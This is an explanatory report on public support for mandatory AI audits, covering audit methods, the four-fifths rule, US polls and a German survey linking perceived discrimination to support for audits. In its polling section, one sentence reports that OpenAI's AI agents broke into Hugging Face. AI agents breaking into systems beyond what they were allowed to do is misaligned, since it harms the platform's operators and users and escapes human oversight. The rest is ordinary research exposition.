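# Public support for mandatory audits of AI companies and its relation to perceived fairness

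## What an AI audit checks, and what surveys mean by support and fairness

An algorithmic audit, or AI audit, is a structured check of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against a stated standard. Companies sometimes arrange audits voluntarily, while an audit mandate is a law or rule that requires them. New York City has had such a mandate since 2023 for software that screens job applicants. In polls, large majorities support mandates for AI companies in general. This may be because people think AI is unfair, want it checked, and would think better of it after an audit. These are separate views, and a person can hold some without the others.

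### What auditors look at, and when

Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, describe an audit as a comparison of a product's actual behavior with clearly stated expectations. They distinguish this from an impact assessment, which is a more open-ended inquiry into how a system may affect the people around it.

A system's outputs are the easiest part to examine. In an output audit, the auditor runs test cases through the system, or collects its past decisions, and compares the results across groups. This requires no access to the system's inner workings. The news organisation ProPublica used this method on risk scores that courts used to predict reoffending. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, reports that ProPublica found the scores wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

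Other audits look more closely at how a system was built and how it works. An auditor of training data asks whom the records cover, whom they leave out, and whose past decisions the system learns to copy. Two researchers who audited pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games, read its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. The consultancy ORCAA instead relied on documents and interviews when it audited HireVue, another screening company.

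The broadest audits cover the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors of the most advanced AI developers examine computing hardware and internal decision-making as well as the models, since a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. The auditors would verify the company's claims, such as how much computing power it used, and evaluate its systems and practices against outside standards. The risks covered include cyberattacks, theft of models and addiction to AI. Someone asked about "audits" in a poll could think of this kind of audit or of a much narrower one that counts how many women got a job interview.

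Audits also differ in timing. The US Food and Drug Administration can examine a medical AI tool before it reaches the market, while other audits recur at fixed intervals or follow a complaint. Raji and colleagues found that in other industries, public inspections tend to start from a complaint or an estimate of risk, because agencies lack the staff to inspect everyone. AI companies also keep changing their systems, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They would supplement periodic reviews with automated monitoring and a new review after any major release or serious incident.

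### Who does the auditing

In a first-party audit, a company audits itself. Its staff have the best access and are well placed to get problems fixed, but the public rarely sees the results. One exception came in 2018, when the press reported that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

A company can also hire a contractor to do the audit, but sources label this arrangement differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?* calls it a second-party audit and reserves "third-party" for auditors who have no contract with the company. Raji and colleagues use "third-party" for ostensibly independent bodies engaged to do the audit, and note that work by journalists and academics does not conventionally count as auditing. ProPublica is therefore a clear example of a third-party auditor under the first definition, though it would hardly count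 as an auditor under the second. A workable compromise is to call an audit third-party if the auditor neither built nor uses the system, and to ask separately who pays.

Who pays for an audit matters a good deal. When pymetrics promoted its audit as third-party, many researchers objected in an open letter because the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Critics of HireVue said it misrepresented its audit's results and put the full report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

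The remaining candidate for auditor is a government agency, which has legal powers but often lacks staff. A 2022 US bill proposed 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, partly to address this shortage. Survey respondents who favour "independent audits" may be picturing a government inspector, when the law in question would let the company choose a consultant.

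### One output audit, with numbers

Suppose a program decides which applicants get an interview. It picks 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. The impact ratio is the selection rate of the group in question divided by that of the most selected group:

$$\frac{40/100}{50/100} = \frac{40}{50} = 0.80$$

US federal guidelines set a benchmark for this ratio, called the four-fifths rule. According to the text reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), enforcement agencies will generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that the selection procedure works to a group's disadvantage. A ratio of exactly 0.80 is not below four-fifths, so the program passes. If it had picked one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.78 and it would have failed.

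A result that turns on one applicant ought to raise the question of chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore require a gap to pass a statistical test as well before they call it adverse impact. The test divides the difference between the two selection rates by the amount of random variation one would expect in it:

$$z = \frac{0.40 - 0.50}{\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.55 \times \left(\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{100}\right)}} \approx -1.42$$

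Here 0.45 is the selection rate for all 200 applicants. Ignoring the sign, the result has to reach 1.96 to count as significant, and 1.42 falls short. A program that treated women and men identically would still produce a gap at least this large about 16 times in 100. If the program instead picked 400 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men, the ratio would still be 0.80, but z would be about 4.5 and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. Under the federal guidelines, a gap smaller than the four-fifths threshold can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

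The ratio also leaves out who was qualified. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) sets it beside another measure, the equal opportunity difference, which compares the share of *qualified* applicants in each group that the system selects. Say 40 of the women and 50 of the men were qualified, and the program picked exactly those people. The equal opportunity difference is zero. But say instead that 60 women were qualified and the program picked only 40 of them, while it picked all 50 qualified men. Then qualified women had a 67% chance and qualified men a 100% chance. The impact ratio is 0.80 in both stories, and an auditor who has only the selection counts cannot tell them apart. (Somebody also has to decide who counts as qualified. pymetrics trains its models on an employer's current staff, so the employer's past hiring shapes the answer.)

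An audit's result also depends on whether applications are pooled or analyzed by position. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by pymetrics. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes comfortably. When the researchers analyzed each position separately, 10.62% of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions had received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. The 10.62% figure is corrected for false positives from running hundreds of tests; without the correction, it is 17.6%. As an analogy, the researchers describe a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, but whose totals could still balance.

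An audit of a single employer, even one that correctly calculates the ratio for each position, can't show whether the same people are being rejected by many employers. In the same data, 4% of people who applied to ten positions were rejected from all ten, more than would be expected by chance.

Failing the four-fifths rule does not prove illegal discrimination. Under US law, an employer can defend a procedure that disadvantages a group by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. That defence is in the statute, so it would remain if the guidelines containing the four-fifths rule were withdrawn. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes the planned withdrawal, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that it has gone to the White House for review.

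### Bias, fairness, trust and support

Measured bias is a difference, found by testing, in how a system treats or depicts groups. The impact ratio is one way to measure it. Perceived fairness is how fair people believe the system to be, regardless of test results. Most survey respondents have never seen a test result, so there is no particular reason to expect their perceptions to match measured bias.

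Even people who see the numbers may interpret them differently from an auditor. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) examined how users judge a system whose performance differs between groups for possibly legitimate reasons. Participants considered whether the system had less data to learn from for one group and how the groups compared to begin with, rather than simply demanding equal results. Self-interest also affects judgments of fairness. Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, cite an experiment in which a favourable outcome raised people's fairness ratings more than the style of explanation they received did.

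Trust in AI is the belief that its results are correct and reliable. It often accompanies perceived fairness, but the two are distinct. Drawing names from a hat to fill a job is fair in an obvious sense, but nobody would trust it to find the best engineer. Conversely, someone might accept that a bank's software predicts defaults accurately and still consider its use of customers' postcodes unfair.

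Stated support is agreement with a policy in a survey, where respondents give up nothing by agreeing. It is a view about what the government should do, and people can hold it without any view about how AI behaves. Someone who thinks today's AI is perfectly fair might still want audits, just as people who have never had food poisoning want restaurant inspections. Others might oppose audits even though they think AI is deeply unfair, because they expect companies to game the audits or would prefer a ban.

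"Fair" can describe a procedure or an outcome. The lottery is a fair procedure, but whether its outcome is fair depends on who deserved the job. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviews 39 studies of how people judge automated decisions and finds both senses in use. Outcome fairness is about who gets what, judged by equality, merit or need. Procedural fairness is about how the decision is made, for instance whether the system applies the same criteria to everyone and whether a person can get a wrong decision reversed. Some computer scientists use "procedural fairness" more narrowly, for whether a system uses sensitive information such as race. The review also covers fairness in how much a system explains and in how it treats people's privacy.

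Because "perceived fairness" has so many meanings, two surveys that both report it may have measured different things. This matters more than usual for audits because the impact ratio measures outcomes, while the existence of an outside check is a feature of the procedure. An audit could plausibly make a process look fairer to someone who still thinks the result was wrong.

### How fairness and support might connect

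Perceived fairness and support for audits could be related in three ways, and more than one may hold at once. First, seeing AI as unfair might make people want audits. If so, people who think AI is biased should support a mandate most strongly, and showing evidence of bias to people who had not thought about it should lead some of them to support one.

Or learning that a system has been audited might make people rate it as fairer. This could be true even if nobody's support for audits had anything to do with bias. If perceived unfairness also increases support for audits, a mandate that reassured the public would weaken one of the public's reasons for wanting it.

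The remaining possibility is that something else causes both attitudes, and general distrust of companies is a good candidate. Someone who thinks large firms cut corners whenever they can will probably call their AI unfair and want it audited, without one opinion causing the other. Survey answers would look the same if perceived unfairness caused support for audits. Telling the two explanations apart requires something that changes people's minds about bias but not their view of companies. If distrust fully explains the link, their support for audits should not change.

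### What each kind of survey can prove

A poll with a good sample can show how many people would agree with a particular wording when it was taken, but not why. Some of the agreement will be acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says.

In a correlational survey, researchers ask the same people several questions and measure which answers go together. They often report the result as a standardised coefficient, which is the number of standard deviations by which the outcome is expected to differ when a predictor is one standard deviation higher. They can adjust for a rival explanation, such as distrust of companies, if they asked about it, but they cannot rule out explanations they did not measure. Because they ask all the questions at once, they usually cannot tell which attitude came first.

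A randomised experiment assigns participants to groups by chance. Half might read about a biased hiring tool and the other half about something neutral. Since the groups are otherwise alike on average, a difference in their later answers beyond what chance would produce must be caused by what they read. The experiment shows this effect only for that text and those participants, and often only over the few minutes between reading and answering.

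In a conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, such as who performs the audit, how often, and whether the public sees the results. Researchers can then estimate how much each feature affects the choice, which is hard to learn by asking directly. But respondents who have to pick one of two audit laws will pick one even if they want neither. If they tend to choose laws with independent auditors, for example, they prefer those auditors to the others offered, but they may not want an audit at all.

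## How many people say they want mandatory audits

In national polls between 2023 and 2026, roughly two-thirds to nine-tenths of American respondents favoured requiring AI companies to go through some kind of audit, test or proof of safety. Between 74% and 78% supported letting the federal government audit AI programs that make important decisions about people. The results depend a good deal on the wording, and hardly any question explains what a company would have to do. All the surveys discussed here are American, so they don't show what people elsewhere think.

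### The main polls

YouGov's question comes closest to describing a mandate for bias audits. YouGov's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) surveyed 1,043 adult citizens from 19 to 21 March 2024. It found that 73% supported Congress "requiring companies to regularly audit their algorithms for bias and discrimination" (45% strongly and 28% somewhat), while 12% opposed it and 15% were not sure. Support was 83% among Democrats and 67% among both Republicans and independents. When YouGov asked the same question in January 2023, support was 69%, according to Voice of the People's *Current Polling on the Government's Role in Regulating AI*. The margin of error is 4 points, so the rise could be chance. The question doesn't mention AI or an outside auditor, so a company could comply by having its own staff run the check.

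In May 2026 The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, commissioned a poll about AI and discrimination. The pollster's memo, *Support for Policies to Prevent AI Discrimination and Bias* (Voss, 2026), gives the wording of the questions. In the poll, 75% of respondents favoured making companies prove that the AI they use to decide on jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate by race, gender or disability, and 66% favoured testing AI systems for racial and gender bias before anyone uses them in hiring, housing and lending. The Leadership Conference presents the 66% as support for government testing, but the question doesn't say who would do the testing.

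| Group | Favour proof of non-discrimination | Favour bias testing before use |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 81% | 74% |
| Independents | 77% | 66% |
| Republicans | 72% | 62% |
| Black | 81% | 69% |
| White | 75% | 67% |
| Latino | 69% | 69% |
| Asian American | 63% | 59% |
| Indigenous | 76% | 57% |

Black respondents supported proof the most, but only by 6 points over white respondents, and the two groups supported testing almost equally. The figures for the smaller groups are rough because the poll reached only 168 Asian American and 134 Indigenous respondents, and the memo notes split sampling, meaning that only part of the sample saw some questions. The Leadership Conference also found that bias testing had the support of 74% of those who expected AI to help them, 68% of those who expected harm, and 50% of those who expected neither, which suggests that fear of AI alone doesn't explain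 the demand for testing.

More recent polls have asked about safety instead of bias and found higher support. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults support requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% oppose it. The same poll found that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who have none. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to a Bloomberg report published in Claims Journal as *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). This was two months after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which gave people a fresh reason to worry. Supporting a safety standard is also not quite the same as supporting an audit, because the question didn't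 specify who would check whether companies meet the standard.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports support for a policy closer to a third-party audit. In June 2026, 89% of 1,690 adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. In *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), published by the advocacy group Demand Progress, 76% of adults thought AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them.

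Elected local officials are less enthusiastic, at least about hiring audits. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,028 county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 2023. Of those asked, 52% agreed that auditing hiring AI for bias would benefit the country, while 72% said the same of regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. Each official saw only five of fifteen policies, so the 52% comes from about 320 to 350 people. Officials could choose a neutral midpoint, which probably explains part of the gap with YouGov's 73%. About half of the officials did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI.

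| Poll | Who paid | Requirement | Support | Way to avoid taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March 2024 | Not stated | Regular audits for bias | 73% | "Not sure" (15%) |
| Demand Progress, 2025 | Advocacy group | Proof of safety before release | 76% | "Unsure" (12%) |
| Voss, May 2026 | Civil rights coalition | Proof of non-discrimination | 75% | "Neither" |
| Voss, May 2026 | Civil rights coalition | Bias testing before use | 66% | "Neither" |
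| Verasight, June 2026 | The pollster | Independent review before release | 89% | None |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | The university | Independent safety standards | 86% | About 5% took no side |
| Hatz and colleagues, 2022–23 | Academic study | Bias audits of hiring AI (local officials) | 52% | Neutral midpoint |

### The University of Maryland surveys

The Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, gives respondents a briefing much like a legislator's before asking their opinion, because an ordinary poll gives people only a few seconds to consider a proposal they may never have thought about. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024) describe this method, which they used to survey 3,610 registered voters in February 2024. Respondents read background and a description of a proposal, judge arguments for and against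 it, and then give their recommendation. Experts from both sides of the debate check the text beforehand.

The group repeated the exercise with 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. In the full questionnaire, Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the briefing described AI's benefits, such as earlier detection of tumours and growth in the world economy. It also described harms from AI programs that had broken regulations, given out wrong information or treated some groups in a biased way. It then contrasted regulation that acts after a product has hurt someone with regulation that tries to prevent the harm, as the government does with new drugs.

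The first proposal, pre-testing, would require new AI programs for decisions on matters such as loans, jobs or medical coverage to pass a test by the government or a government-verified third party before anyone could use them. Respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against, in alternation. One argument in favour was that a program state governments used to detect unemployment fraud had wrongly accused thousands of people. The arguments against included that so much caution would hurt innovation, that companies would pass the cost on to consumers, that the industry could test its products faster than the government, and that federal officials might build their own political bias into the tests.

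Between 77% and 84% of respondents found each argument for pre-testing convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each argument against it convincing. After considering the arguments, 79% favoured pre-testing.

The argument from bias was the least convincing of the five in favour. Among respondents, 77% found it convincing and 33% very convincing, compared with 84% and 47% for the story of the false fraud accusations. Republicans and Democrats hardly differed on it (77% and 79%). People seem to have been more bothered by AI programs making damaging mistakes than by their treating groups unequally, but the fraud story was also much more vivid, and the arguments differed in other ways too.

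The next proposal would let the government audit AI programs already in use for important decisions, or hire independent third parties to audit them. The auditor would test for regulatory compliance, privacy and security, and unintended bias, and the company would have to fix any problems. Support was 78%, compared with 77% when Kull and colleagues used the same description in 2024. Because the proposal combines government and third-party audits, the answers can't show which people prefer.

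The Program for Public Consultation's press release *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 59–69% found the opposing arguments convincing, alongside the final support for both pre-tests and audits. But the ten arguments were all about pre-testing, so these figures don't show that people supported audits despite finding the case against them convincing. Some of the objections, such as the one about officials' political bias, also apply to audits, but respondents heard nothing about how an audit in particular might fail.

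After respondents had answered the question about audits, they heard an argument that pre-tests and audits examine only outputs and cannot cover every possible output. The argument was for the next proposal, which would require companies to disclose how they trained their AI. 78% found the argument convincing, but respondents were not asked about audits again.

Respondents also rated the audit proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". 70% rated it above 5, 15% at 5 and 15% below 5. So at least 8% of the sample favoured the proposal but rated it no better than tolerable. Independents were less enthusiastic, with 65% favouring audits and only 52% rating the proposal above 5.

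In February 2026 the group ran another survey, of 2,509 adults, and Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports 74% support for government audits. This survey was much shorter. The version for competitive states and districts, Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battleground?* (2026), has one sentence on the purpose of the regulations and one line on audits, with no arguments for or against. Comparing the two surveys gives a rough check on how much the briefing and arguments affected support. Support for audits was 4 points lower without them, just inside the surveys' combined margin of error, and support for pre-testing differed by 1 point. The briefing and arguments don't appear to have moved the totals much in either direction.

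Audits had 74% support in the 2026 national survey, the lowest of the seven AI proposals. A new federal agency for AI had 80%, and mandatory labels on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio and video) had 86%. In the 11 states and 28 congressional districts that the group surveyed in May and June, support for audits ranged from 58% to 77%, so the national figure is near the top of that range.

### Did the parties change places?

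Republican support for government audits rose from 74% in the 2024 survey to 82% in the 2025 survey, while Democratic support fell from 82% to 78%. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the two surveys. An obvious explanation is that people are more willing to give auditing powers to a government run by their own party.

The shifts may instead reflect changes in how the survey was done. The 2024 survey covered registered voters, the 2025 survey covered all adults, and the group had also changed its panel suppliers. In Demand Progress's poll, 79% of registered voters wanted proof of safety, against 76% of all adults, so switching from voters to adults might lower support for a proposal by about 3 points. That could explain most of the Democratic decline, but not the 8-point Republican rise, since there is no obvious reason why unregistered Republicans would be so much keener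 on audits than registered ones.

Chance could also explain the Democratic decline. If each party made up about two-fifths of each sample, the z-test used above for hiring rates gives about 1.9 for Democrats, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance, and about 3.6 for Republicans. Allowing for the surveys' weighting would lower both numbers.

The other proposals allow a better test, because both surveys included them and any change in the sample would have affected them too.

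| Proposal | Republicans, 2024 → 2025 → 2026 | Democrats, 2024 → 2025 → 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government pre-tests | 76 → 84 → 78 | 88 → 81 → 82 |
| Government audits | 74 → 82 → 73 | 82 → 78 → 77 |
| Disclosure of training data to government | 67 → 77 → not reported | 81 → 76 → not reported |
| Labels on deepfakes | 83 → 83 → 89 | 85 → 81 → 88 |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign ads | 83 → 83 → 85 | 86 → 78 → 83 |
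| Treaty against autonomous weapons | 77 → 75 → 81 | 85 → 77 → 82 |

From 2024 to 2025, Republican support rose by 8 to 10 points on the three proposals that would let the federal government look inside AI companies' products, but barely changed on deepfakes and weapons. A friendlier president would explain that pattern better than a different mix of respondents would. Democratic support fell on all six proposals, and slightly more on deepfakes and weapons than on the other three. If Democrats had been reacting to Trump's control of the auditors, their support should have fallen most on the three proposals that involve looking inside companies' products.

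According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61% between 2024 and 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. But Democrats' support for government audits fell by only 5 points over those two years, so many Democrats evidently kept supporting audits after losing confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI.

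Geography also counts against the presidential explanation, even for Republicans. In 2024, support for audits was 74% in the most Republican congressional districts and 78% in the most Democratic ones. In 2025, it was 72% in the most Republican states and 83% in the most Democratic ones. States and districts aren't the same thing, but if Republicans across the country had become more supportive of audits, the most Republican places should show at least some increase.

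The other is the 2026 survey, in which Republican support for audits was back at 73%, even though Trump was still in office and the three panel suppliers were the same as in 2025. The shorter question may have caused the drop. If so, it lowered support for audits in particular, since Republican support for deepfake labels rose by 6 points in the same short format. The 82% may also have been partly a fluke.

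Republican support for AI regulation can also rise sharply under a Democratic president. In Hatz and colleagues' surveys of local officials, the share of Republicans who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 43% in 2022 to 68% in 2023. Biden was president throughout, and the most likely cause of the increase is the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys.

The change of president probably raised the Republican figure in 2025, but the effect hasn't lasted. Support for audits was 8 points higher among Democrats than Republicans in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2026. It has never been below 73% in either party.

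### What makes the numbers so high

Some of the support depends on whether people have a way out of the question. In YouGov's poll 73% supported audits, 12% opposed them and 15% were not sure. If one leaves out the people who weren't sure, the very same answers become 86% support:

$$\frac{73}{73 + 12} \approx 0.86$$

Verasight's 89% for independent review came from a question without a "not sure" option. In the same survey, Verasight also asked whether people trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic more to judge whether a particular model was safe. Here people could say they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, and 56% did. The two questions are about different things, so the 56% can't simply be subtracted from the 89%. Still, it is hard to believe that nearly everyone has a settled view on reviewing frontier AI models when most people feel unable to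 say whom they would trust to judge one.

Acquiescence is harder to measure, but the Maryland survey offers a clue because the same people rated arguments on both sides. The first argument for pre-testing was that the government should act before AI causes harm, and 83% found it convincing. The reply was that the government should act only on clear evidence of a problem, and 60% found that convincing. At least 43% (83 + 60 − 100) must therefore have found both convincing. For the other four pairs, the minimum is between 41% and 48%. Some of this overlap is probably people being agreeable, but some is surely reasonable, since a fair-minded person can see merit in both sides and the most common answer to the opposing arguments was "somewhat convincing".

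The 74% support for audits was low compared with support for unrelated policies in the same survey. The Program for Public Consultation's *National Common Ground Surveys* (2026) includes results for 29 other proposals that people could favour or oppose, on subjects such as drug prices, childcare, immigration and foreign aid. Median support for these was 80%, and only three had less support than audits, among them military assistance to Ukraine at 65%. More people favoured $25 billion for preschools (79%) and a visa for long-settled illegal immigrants who pay a penalty and stay out of trouble (77%).

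*Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (Program for Public Consultation, 2026) uses questions that had already won support from both parties in earlier surveys, so high support is partly a selection effect. But the audit question was chosen in the same way, and audits are near the bottom of these popular policies. Since nearly every policy in the survey gets three-quarters support or more, the 74% for audits is closer to ordinary goodwill than to strong public demand.

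Pollsters can avoid acquiescence by asking people to choose between alternatives instead of agreeing with a statement. When the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation did this with Republican voters, 71% preferred mandatory testing, 17% voluntary testing and 12% no testing before release, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that likely voters chose required safety standards over an outright ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. Both groups want more regulation and could write the options to favor it. Even so, their results are not far below those of the yes-or-no polls, so acquiescence probably adds several points to the majority but does not account for it.

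Quinnipiac did mention a trade-off in its poll, and 86% still supported safety standards that might slow AI down. But in the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down, so more than three-quarters of respondents already wanted slower development. A real test would name an effect that people dislike, such as a higher insurance premium or a longer wait for a medical tool, and none of these polls did so in the question itself.

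Pollsters also didn't ask people to rank audits against a competing goal. Quinnipiac found that 69% think it important to stay ahead of China in AI, but Bloomberg's report notes that the poll leaves unclear how people would weigh this against safety. Someone who wants both can say yes to both. The polls don't show whether people would still back audits if a politician told them they had to choose, or whether the issue would affect their vote.

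Support varies with wording even within a single poll. In YouGov's poll, 73% supported bias audits, but only 60% supported "regulating the use of algorithms in high-stakes decision-making", with hiring, mortgages and health care as examples. Naming a harm such as discrimination, or a modest remedy such as an audit, seems to add about 13 points compared with the word "regulating" alone. In the Leadership Conference's poll, proof of non-discrimination drew 9 points more support than testing for racial and gender bias, perhaps because opposing it sounds like defending discrimination.

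Support was 66% to 76% on the advocacy groups' yes-or-no questions, lower than the 86% and 89% that Quinnipiac and Verasight found in polls they paid for themselves. The questions differ too much for this comparison to show that the advocacy groups' wording was unbiased, but slanted wording can't be the main reason for the large majorities.

Limited knowledge does not seem to inflate support either. In the 2025 Maryland survey, 92% of people with a postgraduate education favoured audits, compared with 74% of those with a high school education or less. Independents had heard the least about AI and were the least supportive. If people favoured audits mainly because they didn't understand what they were agreeing to, we would expect more support among the less educated and less informed. Limited knowledge probably does make support easier to change, in either direction, when people hear new arguments.

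The biggest unknown is how much error comes from the opt-in panels that YouGov, Voss and the Maryland group all used. Members of these panels volunteer to take surveys, often for a reward. They may differ from other people in ways that weighting by age or education doesn't correct, and some may click through without reading. The published margins of error don't cover these problems. None of these pollsters put the same audit question to both an opt-in panel and a random sample, so we can't tell how large the error is. Verasight recruited partly by random sampling of addresses and still found 89% support, which is mildly reassuring.

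The Maryland design deals well with one of these problems, which is that people often support regulation in polls only because nobody has told them about the drawbacks, according to critics. The Maryland respondents had read that regulation could raise prices, slow innovation and give officials too much power. Most thought these were decent arguments, and more than three-quarters still favoured audits. But they had no "not sure" option, they didn't have to pay or give up anything in return for audits, and they had just read several pages about what had gone wrong with AI.

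## Whether people who see AI as unfair are the ones who want audits

People who think AI discriminates are a little more likely than others to want it audited, but the link is weak. The best evidence is a German survey on police face recognition, in which people who saw the technology as discriminatory were much more supportive of banning it but only slightly more supportive of having it independently tested. Most polls on audits can't show whether the two views are linked, because the pollsters didn't also ask respondents how unfair they think AI is.

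### How many people worry about bias

Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024, recruited by random sampling of home addresses, and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* that 55% of each group were extremely or very concerned about bias in decisions made by AI. Among the public, similar shares had the same level of concern about job losses (56%) and people losing touch with one another (57%), and a larger share had it about inaccurate information (66%).

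In March of the same year, YouGov had found that 73% wanted companies to audit their algorithms for bias. Strong concern about bias can't account for all of this support. Even if every highly concerned person supported audits, the remaining 18 points would have to come from the 45% who were less concerned. That would be a quarter of all supporters and 40% of the less concerned. The true shares are probably higher, since some highly concerned people presumably oppose audits or aren't sure. But someone who is only somewhat concerned about bias may still want audits because of it.

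Many people also don't have firm views about bias in AI. When Pew asked how well AI designers take account of the perspectives of men, women and various racial groups, about four in ten adults or more were unsure.

Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a good effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public, yet both groups were equally concerned about bias. This suggests that, at least among people who work on AI, concern about bias does not just reflect a dislike of AI.

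Talukdar and Salmani (2026), in *AI, Bias, and Inclusion*, asked 100 students at Mount Royal University in Calgary, Canada, 71 of them men, about both bias and audits. They found that 89% agreed that algorithms can be biased, and 81.4% agreed that AI systems should undergo "equity audits" before public release. The paper breaks down the second figure as 30% strongly agreeing and 49% agreeing, but these are evidently numbers of students. The full breakdown adds up to 97 students, and the 79 who agreed or strongly agreed are 81.4% of them.

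Talukdar and Salmani don't report whether the students who believed AI can be biased were the ones who supported audits, so we can't conclude that this belief is why they want audits. Their survey could hardly have shown a link, because only 11 students didn't agree that AI can be biased, and ten of those were neutral. That leaves almost nobody to compare with the students who agreed. People can also accept that AI can be biased without thinking that any particular system is unfair.

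The closest comparison in the student survey is between women and men. Women were more likely to think that minorities are underrepresented in training data (75% against 46.5%) and more likely to support audits (96.4% against 75%). This is consistent with concern about bias leading to support for audits. However, the survey included only 28 women, the first gap is not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and the second is not significant even before correction. The main results also include fifteen students who failed an attention check.

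### The German survey on face recognition

Kieslich and Lünich (2024) measured the link directly in *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification*, using a survey of 983 German citizens from June and July 2023. Remote biometric identification means recognising people from a distance, usually by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. The participants were volunteers from a panel that academics maintain for research, so they may not be typical of Germans.

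Participants first rated their trust in AI, for example whether its decisions are reliable. They then read one of four descriptions of how the police might use face recognition. The police either identified people in real time or analysed footage afterwards, and they did so either to find serious criminals or to protect public events. Next came five statements about discrimination, which participants rated from 1 to 5:

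- Face recognition creates injustices.
- It systematically puts certain groups at a disadvantage.
- It reinforces existing inequalities.
- It creates new inequalities.
- It leads to discrimination.

The average of such ratings is a measure of perceived *un*fairness. It concerns outcomes for groups much more than procedure.

Finally, participants rated three possible rules on the same scale. One would ban the technology. Another would require police forces to have an independent company, such as TÜV, test the system for dangers before introducing it. (TÜV organisations carry out Germany's compulsory car inspections, so most Germans know them.) The third would require the police to register their systems, and how they work, in a public database.

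Kieslich and Lünich analysed the answers with a structural model, which estimates several relationships at once. In their model, trust can be related to support for a rule directly, and also indirectly, through perceived discrimination. The total effect is the sum of the two. For instance, one point more trust in the police went with about 0.35 points less perceived discrimination, and one point more perceived discrimination went with 0.162 points more support for audits. The total effect of trust in the police on support for audits is therefore:

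$$\underbrace{0.025}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{(-0.35 \times 0.162)}_{\text{through perceived discrimination}} \approx -0.03$$

This is too small to distinguish from zero. The table gives the main results for all three rules.

| | Ban | Independent test | Public register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived discrimination, standardised coefficient | 0.413 | 0.124 | 0.151 |
| Change in support per point of perceived discrimination | +0.543 | +0.162 | +0.258 |
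| Change in support for three points more | +1.6 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Trust in the police, standardised total effect | −0.253 | −0.019 (not significant) | −0.060 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI, standardised total effect | −0.178 | −0.036 (not significant) | −0.020 (not significant) |

If two people are alike in everything else the model includes, but one scores 1.5 on perceived discrimination and the other 4.5, the model predicts that the second will be 1.6 points more supportive of a ban. That is enough to go from mild opposition to leaning in favour. For audits, the predicted difference is half a point. Three points on perceived discrimination is about two and a half standard deviations, so most pairs of people would differ by much less.

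The gap between bans and audits is unlikely to be due to sampling error. The 95% confidence interval for the three-point difference runs from 1.4 to 1.9 for a ban and from 0.2 to 0.8 for audits. The interval for the register overlaps with the one for audits, so it isn't clear that those two differ. Squaring the coefficients gives an upper limit on how much of the variation in support perceived discrimination accounts for by itself, which is 17% for a ban and 1.5% for audits.

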